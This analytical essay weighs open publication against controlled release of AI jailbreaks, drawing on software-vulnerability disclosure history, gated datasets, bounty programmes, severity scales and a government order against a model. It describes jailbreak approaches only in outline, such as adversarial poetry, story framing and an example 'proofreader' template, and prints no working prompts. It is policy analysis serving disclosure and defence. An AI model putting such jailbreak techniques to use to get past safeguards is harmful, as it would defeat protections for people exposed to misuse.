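Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to counter than software flaws because it often exploits how people deal with one another. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection may not solve the problem. Grover's developers, who built it to write fake news, found that once their detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for cloned voices could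 require surveillance of calls and would flag some genuine ones. Defenders also have less need of publication, because they are often large technology companies that could have found the same insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They call their analysis preliminary and offer no way to measure the factors or weigh them against each other. They also acknowledge that openness lets outsiders hold AI laboratories to account. Their test counts only the security benefits of openness and excludes others, such as scientific progress, so a publication could fail it and still be worth making.

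Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general, before ChatGPT, and their reasoning only partly fits jailbreaks. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers has one owner, who can update it for everyone at once, and in this way it is more like a website than a social habit. But the owner may not be able to find a complete fix. CNAS calls jailbreaks fundamental to machine learning because no model perfectly learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in the Indian Express, thinks safeguards will probably remain a challenge for some time.

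Developers may also be reluctant to make some fixes because they could block legitimate uses. LayerX reported a jailbreak to Anthropic that made Claude carry out attacks on computer networks. Companies simulate such attacks to test their own defences, so blocking the jailbreak might stop them as well as criminals. It was still unpatched weeks after the report. Anthropic's scale allows for a higher severity rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch.

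In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed, because people could use it in the meantime to collect dangerous information. They hold this view even though they dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term effort, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

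The two positions call for different restrictions. If the library could make its chatbot stop giving away endings within two weeks of learning about the proofreader story, a reader who found the jailbreak would have a reason to wait two weeks before publishing it, but not to keep it secret forever. But if every new story about working in publishing brought the problem back, the library could never name a date when it would be safe to publish the method.

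The argument from incomplete fixes applies more to descriptions than to templates. A developer can often block a particular text without fixing the weakness behind it, so the idea may still work after every prompt built on it is blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they don't call for removing descriptions and would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

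Permanent removal is justified only if publication helps attackers more than defenders over the whole life of the weakness, and attackers are unlikely to find the weakness unaided. It is hard to show both at once, because the more fundamental a weakness is, the more ways there probably are to exploit it, and the more likely an attacker is to find one without help.

### The harm grows with what models can do

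A jailbreak can't make a model do more than it is capable of, so successful jailbreaks become more dangerous as models improve. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models already make it easier to carry out attacks that used to take considerable effort or expertise, such as phishing emails tailored to each victim.

Anthropic offers some evidence in a study of 832 accounts that used AI for cyber operations. It scored each account on how much the AI had helped the user plan attacks, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. However, a change in which accounts it caught could explain part of the rise, and the scores measure help with planning rather than damage.

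The concern about biological and chemical weapons is mostly about what could happen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some former Boko Haram members said they were willing to use such weapons, and add that jailbroken models may already be able to help. US officials acted on a similar fear about hacking when they issued their order against Fable 5.

Shevlane and Dafoe give another reason not to judge a publication only by the harm it can do today. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, some critics replied that its output was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Later research began to remove that limitation. Likewise, a jailbreak template that gets only mediocre advice from a current model might get much better advice from the next one, if it still works.

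But more capable models matter only if they give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for helping an attacker, since every security scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that it is hard to set a threshold for extreme risk when today's advanced capability may become routine in defence. It adds that the ability to find a flaw helps both attackers exploit it and defenders patch it.

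Greater model capability alone therefore does not justify removal. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, higher stakes magnify the effect of publication, whether good or bad. Publishing a template that helps criminals more than developers does more harm as models improve, but so does removing one that mainly helps developers repair their safeguards.

The effect also varies with the material. An unchanged universal template that still works can become more dangerous when a better model comes out. A harmful output saved from an older model doesn't become more dangerous, and may become less so if its contents become common knowledge.

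## The case for open publication

Supporters of open publication borrow much of their case from computer security, where people debated publishing working attacks long before ChatGPT. They say removal hides jailbreaks from outside researchers more than from attackers. They also expect developers to fix weaknesses sooner and describe them more honestly when anyone can test for them.

### Full disclosure in computer security

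In the early 2000s, someone who found a software flaw had two main ways to publicise it. They could report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that published advisories with links to any available patch and enough detail for users to protect themselves. They could also post the details on a public mailing list such as Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw to attack a computer) and sometimes before a patch existed. Publishing without waiting for the vendor became known as full disclosure.

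*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises the dispute that followed. Supporters said that immediate publication pushed vendors to release patches early, while opponents said it left users defenceless. In a 2004 mathematical model by Arora, Telang and Xu, publishing after a deadline was better for society than either secrecy or instant publication. A deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to hurry.

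Google follows a similar policy. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Google tells software publishers that it will release details of a flaw within 90 days of notifying them, with a few exceptions. Once a patch is out, security researchers routinely publish exploit code. Metasploit, an open-source toolkit that both criminals and defenders use, contains attacks on a great many patched flaws.

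### Four reasons to keep jailbreaks public

One reason to publish jailbreaks openly is that attackers can share them in private anyway. The security firm Tenable made this argument about exploit code in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, saying that a removal had cut off defenders while attackers passed the code around underground forums. Attackers share jailbreaks privately too, as the training sessions for Boko Haram commanders show. University researchers have no access to such sessions and depend on what people post publicly. But the argument applies only to attackers with private sources, not to amateurs who could have found a template only on an open forum.

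Publicity may also make developers fix flaws. A developer who learns of a jailbreak privately can put off the repair, as Anthropic may have done with the one LayerX reported. If the public can see that a jailbreak works, customers and journalists can ask why it hasn't been fixed. However, they may not need the template for this, because a recorded demonstration with the dangerous parts removed could embarrass the developer enough.

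The need to check safety claims is a better reason to publish exact wording. Anthropic had outside testers attack Fable 5 before release, but a customer who didn't choose those testers and can't repeat their work has to trust the result. Suppose the library announces that its chatbot no longer gives away endings. Any reader could test that claim by trying the proofreader template on 50 novels, but only if the template is public. Independent checks can catch researchers' mistakes as well as developers'. Chouldechova's team could check the forbidden requests in an earlier comparison only because its creators had published them.

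A public template is an imperfect test, though, because the library could train its chatbot to refuse that one story without fixing the underlying weakness. A reader who wants to know whether the weakness is gone needs to try new stories as well as the old one.

Finally, some defenders have few examples of their own. Developers of popular chatbots can collect attacks from their own services, but a small company that builds a safety classifier for an open model may have to start with public collections, as Piet and colleagues did. Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that defenders against AI misuse are often large technology companies, but this argument concerns defenders that are not. They need many templates, though the templates don't have to be available to everyone.

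Many security researchers accept that publication helps attackers and still favour it. Tavis Ormandy, of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, said in 2021 that it was unfortunate nobody could share tools with professionals without also giving them to attackers, but he believed the benefits outweighed the risks. He was commenting on a GitHub decision that brought most of these arguments into the open.

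### The ProxyLogon dispute

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. It released patches, but Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) cites an estimate that 125,000 servers were still unpatched a week later. The flaws, and the code that exploits them, became known as ProxyLogon.

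On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into one attack. He had worked out how to exploit them by studying Microsoft's patches, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Jang said he wanted to give people a last chance to patch their servers "before everything go burning", as Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports.

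Jang had also broken the code on purpose. He said it would crash with many errors, "Just for trolling the reader", according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021). This gave little protection, because three other researchers found that the code worked after some adjustments.

The code was online for about six hours before GitHub removed it. GitHub acknowledged that exploit code has educational and research value, but said it had to balance this against "keeping the broader ecosystem safe". It said its policies ruled out the code because the code attacked a recently disclosed flaw that hackers were exploiting. Jang told Vice that he didn't mind the removal.

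Other researchers objected to the removal. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security firm TrustedSec, was "completely speechless" that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would remove code that attacked its own product even though a patch was already available. Katie Moussouris argued that exploit code can give organisations the incentive they need to patch, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Other analysts replied that some small organisations can't patch quickly however strong the incentive.

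GitHub had defenders too. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, called it reckless to release a nearly complete attack while more than 50,000 servers were unpatched. Matt Graeber, of the firm Red Canary, suggested that researchers study exploits privately and publish defensive advice instead. This would have helped organisations protect themselves, but they would have had to trust the researcher's account of the attack.

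Some critics accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft. Hutchins answered that GitHub had also removed attacks on other companies' products, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved. But The Record reports that Microsoft's own security team removed the code, while GitHub described the decision as its own. The accusation remains unproven. The same suspicion could arise if GitHub removed a jailbreak for one of Microsoft's AI services, even for a good reason.

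Copies of the code stayed online elsewhere, and GitHub later let Jang and others upload it again. The removal probably gave server owners little protection, since attackers could still get the code. Defenders could get it too, so Tenable overstated how much they had lost.

### How GitHub changed its policy

In late April 2021 GitHub asked for comments on a draft policy on exploits and malware. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would ban, from "at-rest code" for research, which it would welcome (Hanley, 2021). The draft would have banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". It also said GitHub would generally leave research exploits up but might restrict one that still posed a risk.

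Most commenters disliked the draft, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates*. Jason Lang, a consultant at TrustedSec, said it made GitHub the judge of what causes harm, and that some people might say all of Metasploit does. Robert Graham, of Errata Security, pointed out that hackers' tools already downloaded his code automatically, so he would technically break the rule without choosing to. Hanley conceded that the attempt at clarity had "fallen short", SC Media reports.

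In June GitHub adopted a revised version. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* lists four changes made in response to comments. GitHub replaced the wording that Lang and Graham had criticised with an explicit permission for dual-use research and a narrow definition of technical harm, both of which it still uses. It also added an appeals process and advised projects to name a contact for complaints.

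The researchers got most of what they wanted. The Hacker News (2021) takes the new policy to mean that GitHub will leave exploit code up unless someone builds it directly into an active attack campaign. On that reading, Jang's code would probably have stayed online. But Tenable had asked GitHub to remove any wording that would let it censor dual-use content, and GitHub kept the power to restrict or remove such content in cases of widespread abuse. Jang had posted his code as a gist, which GitHub can't put behind a login, so GitHub might still have had to delete the code if it was being widely abused.

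### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

The ProxyLogon dispute consisted mostly of predictions, but economists have tried to measure the effects of disclosure. In a 2005 paper, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined CERT/CC's records with SecurityFocus' database of flaws. They concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, especially when the disclosure came from CERT/CC. They later published a journal article on the question, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

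In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger reanalyses the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the vendor. The blogger suggests this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After using a statistical model to adjust for severity and other factors, however, the blogger concludes that patches took 35% longer on average after private disclosure.

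This conclusion appears to be mistaken. The model estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at any moment, given that it hasn't already done so. The post reports a positive figure for private disclosure, which would normally mean that patches came sooner, as they did in the raw data. The post also describes the model's fit as very poor, so the model is weak evidence for either side. The original team's finding supports the argument from publicity, but the reanalysis doesn't confirm that finding.

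### Whether disclosure leads to more attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, set up to record break-in attempts. They picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. In any given period, some flaws were still secret, some were public but unpatched, and the rest had patches. The team could measure how attacks changed when a flaw moved from one group to another.

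In a simple comparison, disclosure increased attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, but that figure seems to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, average attacks on published, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per day, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the average effect to about 0.25. The team's preferred regression, which allows for lasting differences between flaws, put the effect at 0.11. All three figures indicate an increase, but they are based on few cases, since attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

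Arora and colleagues also found that when vendors published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. They suggest that attackers learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw, as Jang did. They acknowledge that their study counted attempts rather than damage, and that honeypots probably record too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

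Later research suggests that disclosure may affect the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws that went through a more limited process. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached a larger share of potential targets, but their total volume did not change. The effect was stronger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy.

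Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to fix these flaws, even once they had the patch, which counts against the claim that public exploits make people hurry. But the sample included only exploited flaws, so the study can't show how often publication leads to an attack. The researchers add that published code may simply make attacks easier to detect, because antivirus companies can learn to recognise it.

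Together, these studies support publishing after a fix more than publishing before one. They provide some evidence that disclosure leads vendors to release fixes sooner, and stronger evidence that it leads to earlier attacks.

### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

After Microsoft released patches for Exchange, thousands of organisations still had to install them, and Jang published his code partly to frighten them into doing so. The developer of a hosted chatbot can update it for every user, so there are no slow users to warn, which removes one reason to publish working jailbreaks. Publishing after a complete fix is also safer, because nobody is still running the old version. Neither point applies to open models, because the developer can't update downloaded copies.

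Attackers also learn less from a chatbot's update than from a software patch. They can take a patch apart to find the flaw it repairs, so hiding exploit code may delay skilled attackers only briefly. When a hosted model is updated, they get no files to study and can only send the model more prompts. An unpublished jailbreak template may therefore stay secret longer than an exploit, which favours restriction.

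Jailbreaks without a complete fix give both sides an argument. A software patch usually closes a specific hole, and a 90-day disclosure deadline works because the vendor can reasonably finish within it. No such deadline suits a jailbreak that lacks a complete fix, which supports restriction. But a partial fix is also easy to present as complete, and outsiders who have the examples are better able to notice. Permanent secrecy would leave customers relying on a safeguard without knowing its weakness.

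The victims also differ. The person at risk from an Exchange flaw usually runs an Exchange server, and can patch it or switch it off after reading about the flaw. Arora and colleagues include such precautions in their model as a reason attacks might eventually fall after publication. The victim of a phishing email written with a jailbroken chatbot may never have used the chatbot, and gains nothing from reading the jailbreak template. This seriously weakens the analogy, because much of the benefit of full disclosure comes from warning people who can protect themselves.

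Prompt injection is closer than jailbreaking to an ordinary software security problem. If researchers publish hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak its user's email, a company using the assistant can disconnect it from company mailboxes until the developer responds. The argument for warning the public is therefore stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, though companies may need only a description of the attack to know what to disconnect.

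## The case for controlled release

Controlled release means choosing who may see a jailbreak, how much of it and when. Its supporters accept that a working template helps people who couldn't have written one, and that outsiders need examples to check a developer's claims. They therefore favour restricting access to the examples over deleting them or leaving them open to everyone. They use gated datasets, papers that leave out or alter the prompts, coordinated disclosure, and programmes through which researchers report jailbreaks to a developer, sometimes for money.

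Under controlled release, the reader who found the proofreader jailbreak would tell the library, wait while it retrained the chatbot, and then publish a general description of the weakness. They would share the template only with people who had a good reason to test it. Much of the disagreement about controlled release is over who should decide what counts as a good reason.

### Gated datasets

Owners of gated datasets differ widely in what they ask of applicants. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research centre, released WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples for safety training, many of them jailbreaks. Applicants filled in a form with their name, employer, location and intended use, and accepted the institute's guidelines on responsible use. Anyone who completed the form got access automatically.

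The institute was stricter with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations people had with ChatGPT. It published a version without the conversations that automatic filters had marked as toxic. People who wanted the full version had to explain why they needed it and wait for approval.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023 by a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, also holds a million conversations, with 25 different models. Some of the conversations include jailbreak attempts. The licence forbids identifying the people in the conversations or passing the data on, and the owners can order anyone with a copy to delete it.

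These conditions do more for privacy and record-keeping than for preventing misuse. A researcher who fills in WildJailbreak's form under their real name risks their reputation if they misuse the data, but someone who gives a false name doesn't. WildChat's manual approval is a stronger barrier, but a filter for toxic language is a poor way to find jailbreaks, because it can miss a politely worded template and flag a rude conversation that wouldn't help anyone attack a model.

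Access controls also affect honest researchers. Someone who uses LMSYS-Chat-1M can't attach the conversations to a paper, so each reader who wants to check the work has to apply for access separately, and the owners could withdraw the data before then. An owner who admits only people with university posts would exclude the hobbyists who, according to Shen and colleagues, write most public jailbreaks.

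### Papers that leave out the prompts

Researchers can also publish their results without releasing the prompts, as Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) did in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems that each contained a forbidden request and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of attempts produced a harmful output. They then had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a public safety benchmark into verse, which raised the success rate from 8% to 43%.

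The Indian Express put the number of systems at 31. That figure probably comes from a later study by the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models with other literary and scholarly styles.

Bisconti and colleagues published the success rate for each model and each poem, each poem's subject, the source of the 1,200 requests and a description of the instructions they gave the rewriting model. They withheld the 20 poems, citing safety, and didn't print the exact instructions. They instead printed a harmless poem about a baker, which shows the form without a forbidden request.

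The laboratory explained its policy more fully in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks disguised as stories. It withheld the prompts and outputs because they were harmful, and described the template only in general terms because the full text would have made the dangerous behaviour easy to reproduce. The laboratory said that qualified professionals could still reproduce the set-up from the paper.

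Readers can catch some mistakes in the poetry study from the part that was published. For example, the text gives a success rate of 45–55% for Anthropic's models on the 20 poems, but the table gives 10% to 45%. In the larger experiment, three models classified about 60,000 replies, and human readers labelled 600 replies to test the models' accuracy. Nobody outside the team can repeat that test without the replies.

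It is harder to say how much danger the team prevented by withholding the poems. The automatic rewrites did fairly well compared with the handwritten poems, although the two sets contained different requests. This suggests an attacker gets much of the benefit from the idea alone, which the paper's title reveals. However, the rewriting model was given five of the withheld poems as style examples, and someone without them might do worse. Withholding probably protects more when a jailbreak depends on exact wording, as the attacks in Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's experiment did.

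The results can also help an attacker. Success rates on the handwritten poems ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for another, so the table shows which models are easiest to attack, which a company also needs to know when choosing a model for its customers.

A harmless stand-in like the baker poem can copy the original so closely that a reader can change the subject and have a working template, or so loosely that it doesn't help anyone repeat the study. The researchers have to judge for themselves how close to make it, and their readers can't easily tell whether they got it right.

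### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw agrees with the developer on when to publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older custom in software security, where researchers said nothing publicly for a few months while the company repaired the flaw, but could privately warn others affected. They want similar terms for jailbreaks, so that researchers could tell governments and other developers whose models had the same weakness before publishing.

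Reporting a jailbreak to the developer works only if the developer responds. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts redacted. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's channels, which consist of a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither lets the user describe how the jailbreak works.

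They suggest that some developers may ignore reports for fear of being sued, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this is why xAI didn't respond, and a badly run inbox would explain the lack of response equally well.

People who find jailbreaks may publish them if companies ignore their private reports. Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who noticed X's new terms, began publishing his methods after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to a Time article cited in Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). He now runs a Discord community where more than 20,000 members develop jailbreaks together.

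Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to negotiate with each company separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would check the identity of anyone submitting a report, rate the jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and help the finders publish after the delay. CERT/CC has done much the same for software flaws since 1988.

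Parts of such a system already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to respond. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also agreed to share information about jailbreaks with one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how often they share this information.

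### The Fable 5 order

Telling a government about a jailbreak can have much larger effects than telling the model's developer, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

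Within 48 hours, Pliny announced on X that he had got past Fable 5's safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed this, saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs he posted and that others contained only general information from public sources.

The finding that led to the model being taken offline came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on 11 June. Fortune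 could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had requested feedback on the model.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026), the letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and mentioned a fear that military intelligence services in Russia, China or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

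Anthropic complied but objected. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could launch anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

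Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. Its first statement didn't mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company disclosed in its post of 30 June. Anthropic had eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, attempt the same demonstration, and says that all of them succeeded. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and people who haven't seen Amazon's report can't check it.

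The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

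The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not reworded versions of it. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but doesn't say how many more. It adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, it is hard to see why a narrow jailbreak justified the recall.

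The episode gave people who find jailbreaks a new reason to keep them secret. On 24 July Pliny said he was withholding what he claimed was a universal jailbreak, partly because he feared further bans on models. Nobody else can test such a claim while the prompt is secret. If this fear is common, it could discourage private reports as well as public posts, since Amazon's private finding still led to a ban.

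### Reporting programmes

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a new reporting programme for the model, run through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. It also set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The new programme's terms are much looser than those of the older programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The following comparison is based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

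| Programme | Who may take part | What participants may publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | People whom OpenAI accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without consent; the agreement covers prompts, outputs and findings | Bounty |
| Anthropic, weapons | People whom Anthropic accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Bounty |
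| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nobody, because their security programmes exclude jailbreaks | No agreed terms | None |

Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Paying for reports can provide that channel. A non-disclosure agreement also stops a participant from posting a working prompt before the developer has dealt with it.

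The agreements go further than this purpose requires, because they still apply after the jailbreak is fixed. They also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement, particularly if they may not get paid. When OpenAI opened a programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, made similar complaints. One was interested in the subject but called an agreement "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away.

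Participants also can't see how the developer grades their reports. A company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low rating, and participants may have to keep quiet even if it rejects their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both test safeguards professionally, so they would benefit from better terms, but they quote the companies' own rules when describing the existing terms.

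They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to political pressure. They think the company needed to show that it handled hacking jailbreaks well after the government's order, and has faced no such pressure over weapons. A weapons programme may also have a safety reason to keep outputs secret permanently, since they remain harmful after the model is fixed. That reason doesn't explain why a participant can't publish a general description of a jailbreak that no longer works.

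### A common severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard for rating jailbreaks. It published a draft within days, as *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft and asks for criticism.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor first scores how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. If it adds nothing, the rating is 0 and the assessment stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds scores for the number of different attacks it helps with, the effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The assessor can raise the resulting level but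 not lower it.

By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, weaker models could do the same work, so the rating would presumably be 0. But the officials who issued the order evidently thought the jailbreak mattered and might have scored it differently. With a common scale, both sides answer the same questions, but the scale doesn't determine who decides when their answers differ.

The scale gives a lower score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if a developer uses the total to decide what to fix first, a researcher who reports privately could wait longer for a fix than one who posts the prompt on X. The assessor can raise a rating, which could prevent this if the developer wants to use that option.

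0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scoring system. 0DIN, a network that collects reports of jailbreaks, rates each one from 0 to 10. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, 15% on the share of tested models it affects, and the rest on how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model tested therefore earns 4 points for that alone, and its score is the same whether or not it is public. Anthropic's scale measures breadth by the number of different attacks, so a jailbreak that affects only one company's model can still score highly.

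### Who chooses the researchers

The main objection to controlled release is that the people who control access often have something to lose from the research. A developer may prefer testers who won't embarrass it, and can keep a critic out of a bounty programme without giving a reason. Dataset owners usually have less to lose, but they can also refuse applicants.

Developers can also restrict research in ways that researchers don't notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The policy wasn't about access to jailbreaks, but a tester who doesn't know about a hidden limit could mistake it for a property of the model.

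One reply is to let researchers test models without the developer's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, they would not sue researchers for good-faith work in the public interest that followed established practices for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not close researchers' accounts for the same work. The second promise matters because testing for harmful outputs is likely to break the developer's usage policy.

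Longpre and colleagues think it most important that companies not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. They found that Meta and Anthropic had reserved this power for themselves. If nobody independent makes the decision, a researcher's safe harbour would depend on the goodwill of the company they had criticised.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, combined this idea with coordinated disclosure. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. The plan is similar to the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a year later.

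Safe harbours have spread slowly. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that existing protections still might not cover jailbreak researchers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A safe harbour protects only testing, so it doesn't give researchers the templates that platforms have deleted or that other people have submitted to bounty programmes. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution for possessing an illegal image.

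Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets national regulators, rather than companies, decide some requests for access to data. Approved researchers can demand data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The regulator is usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base.

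Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well platforms deal with those risks. They must also publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

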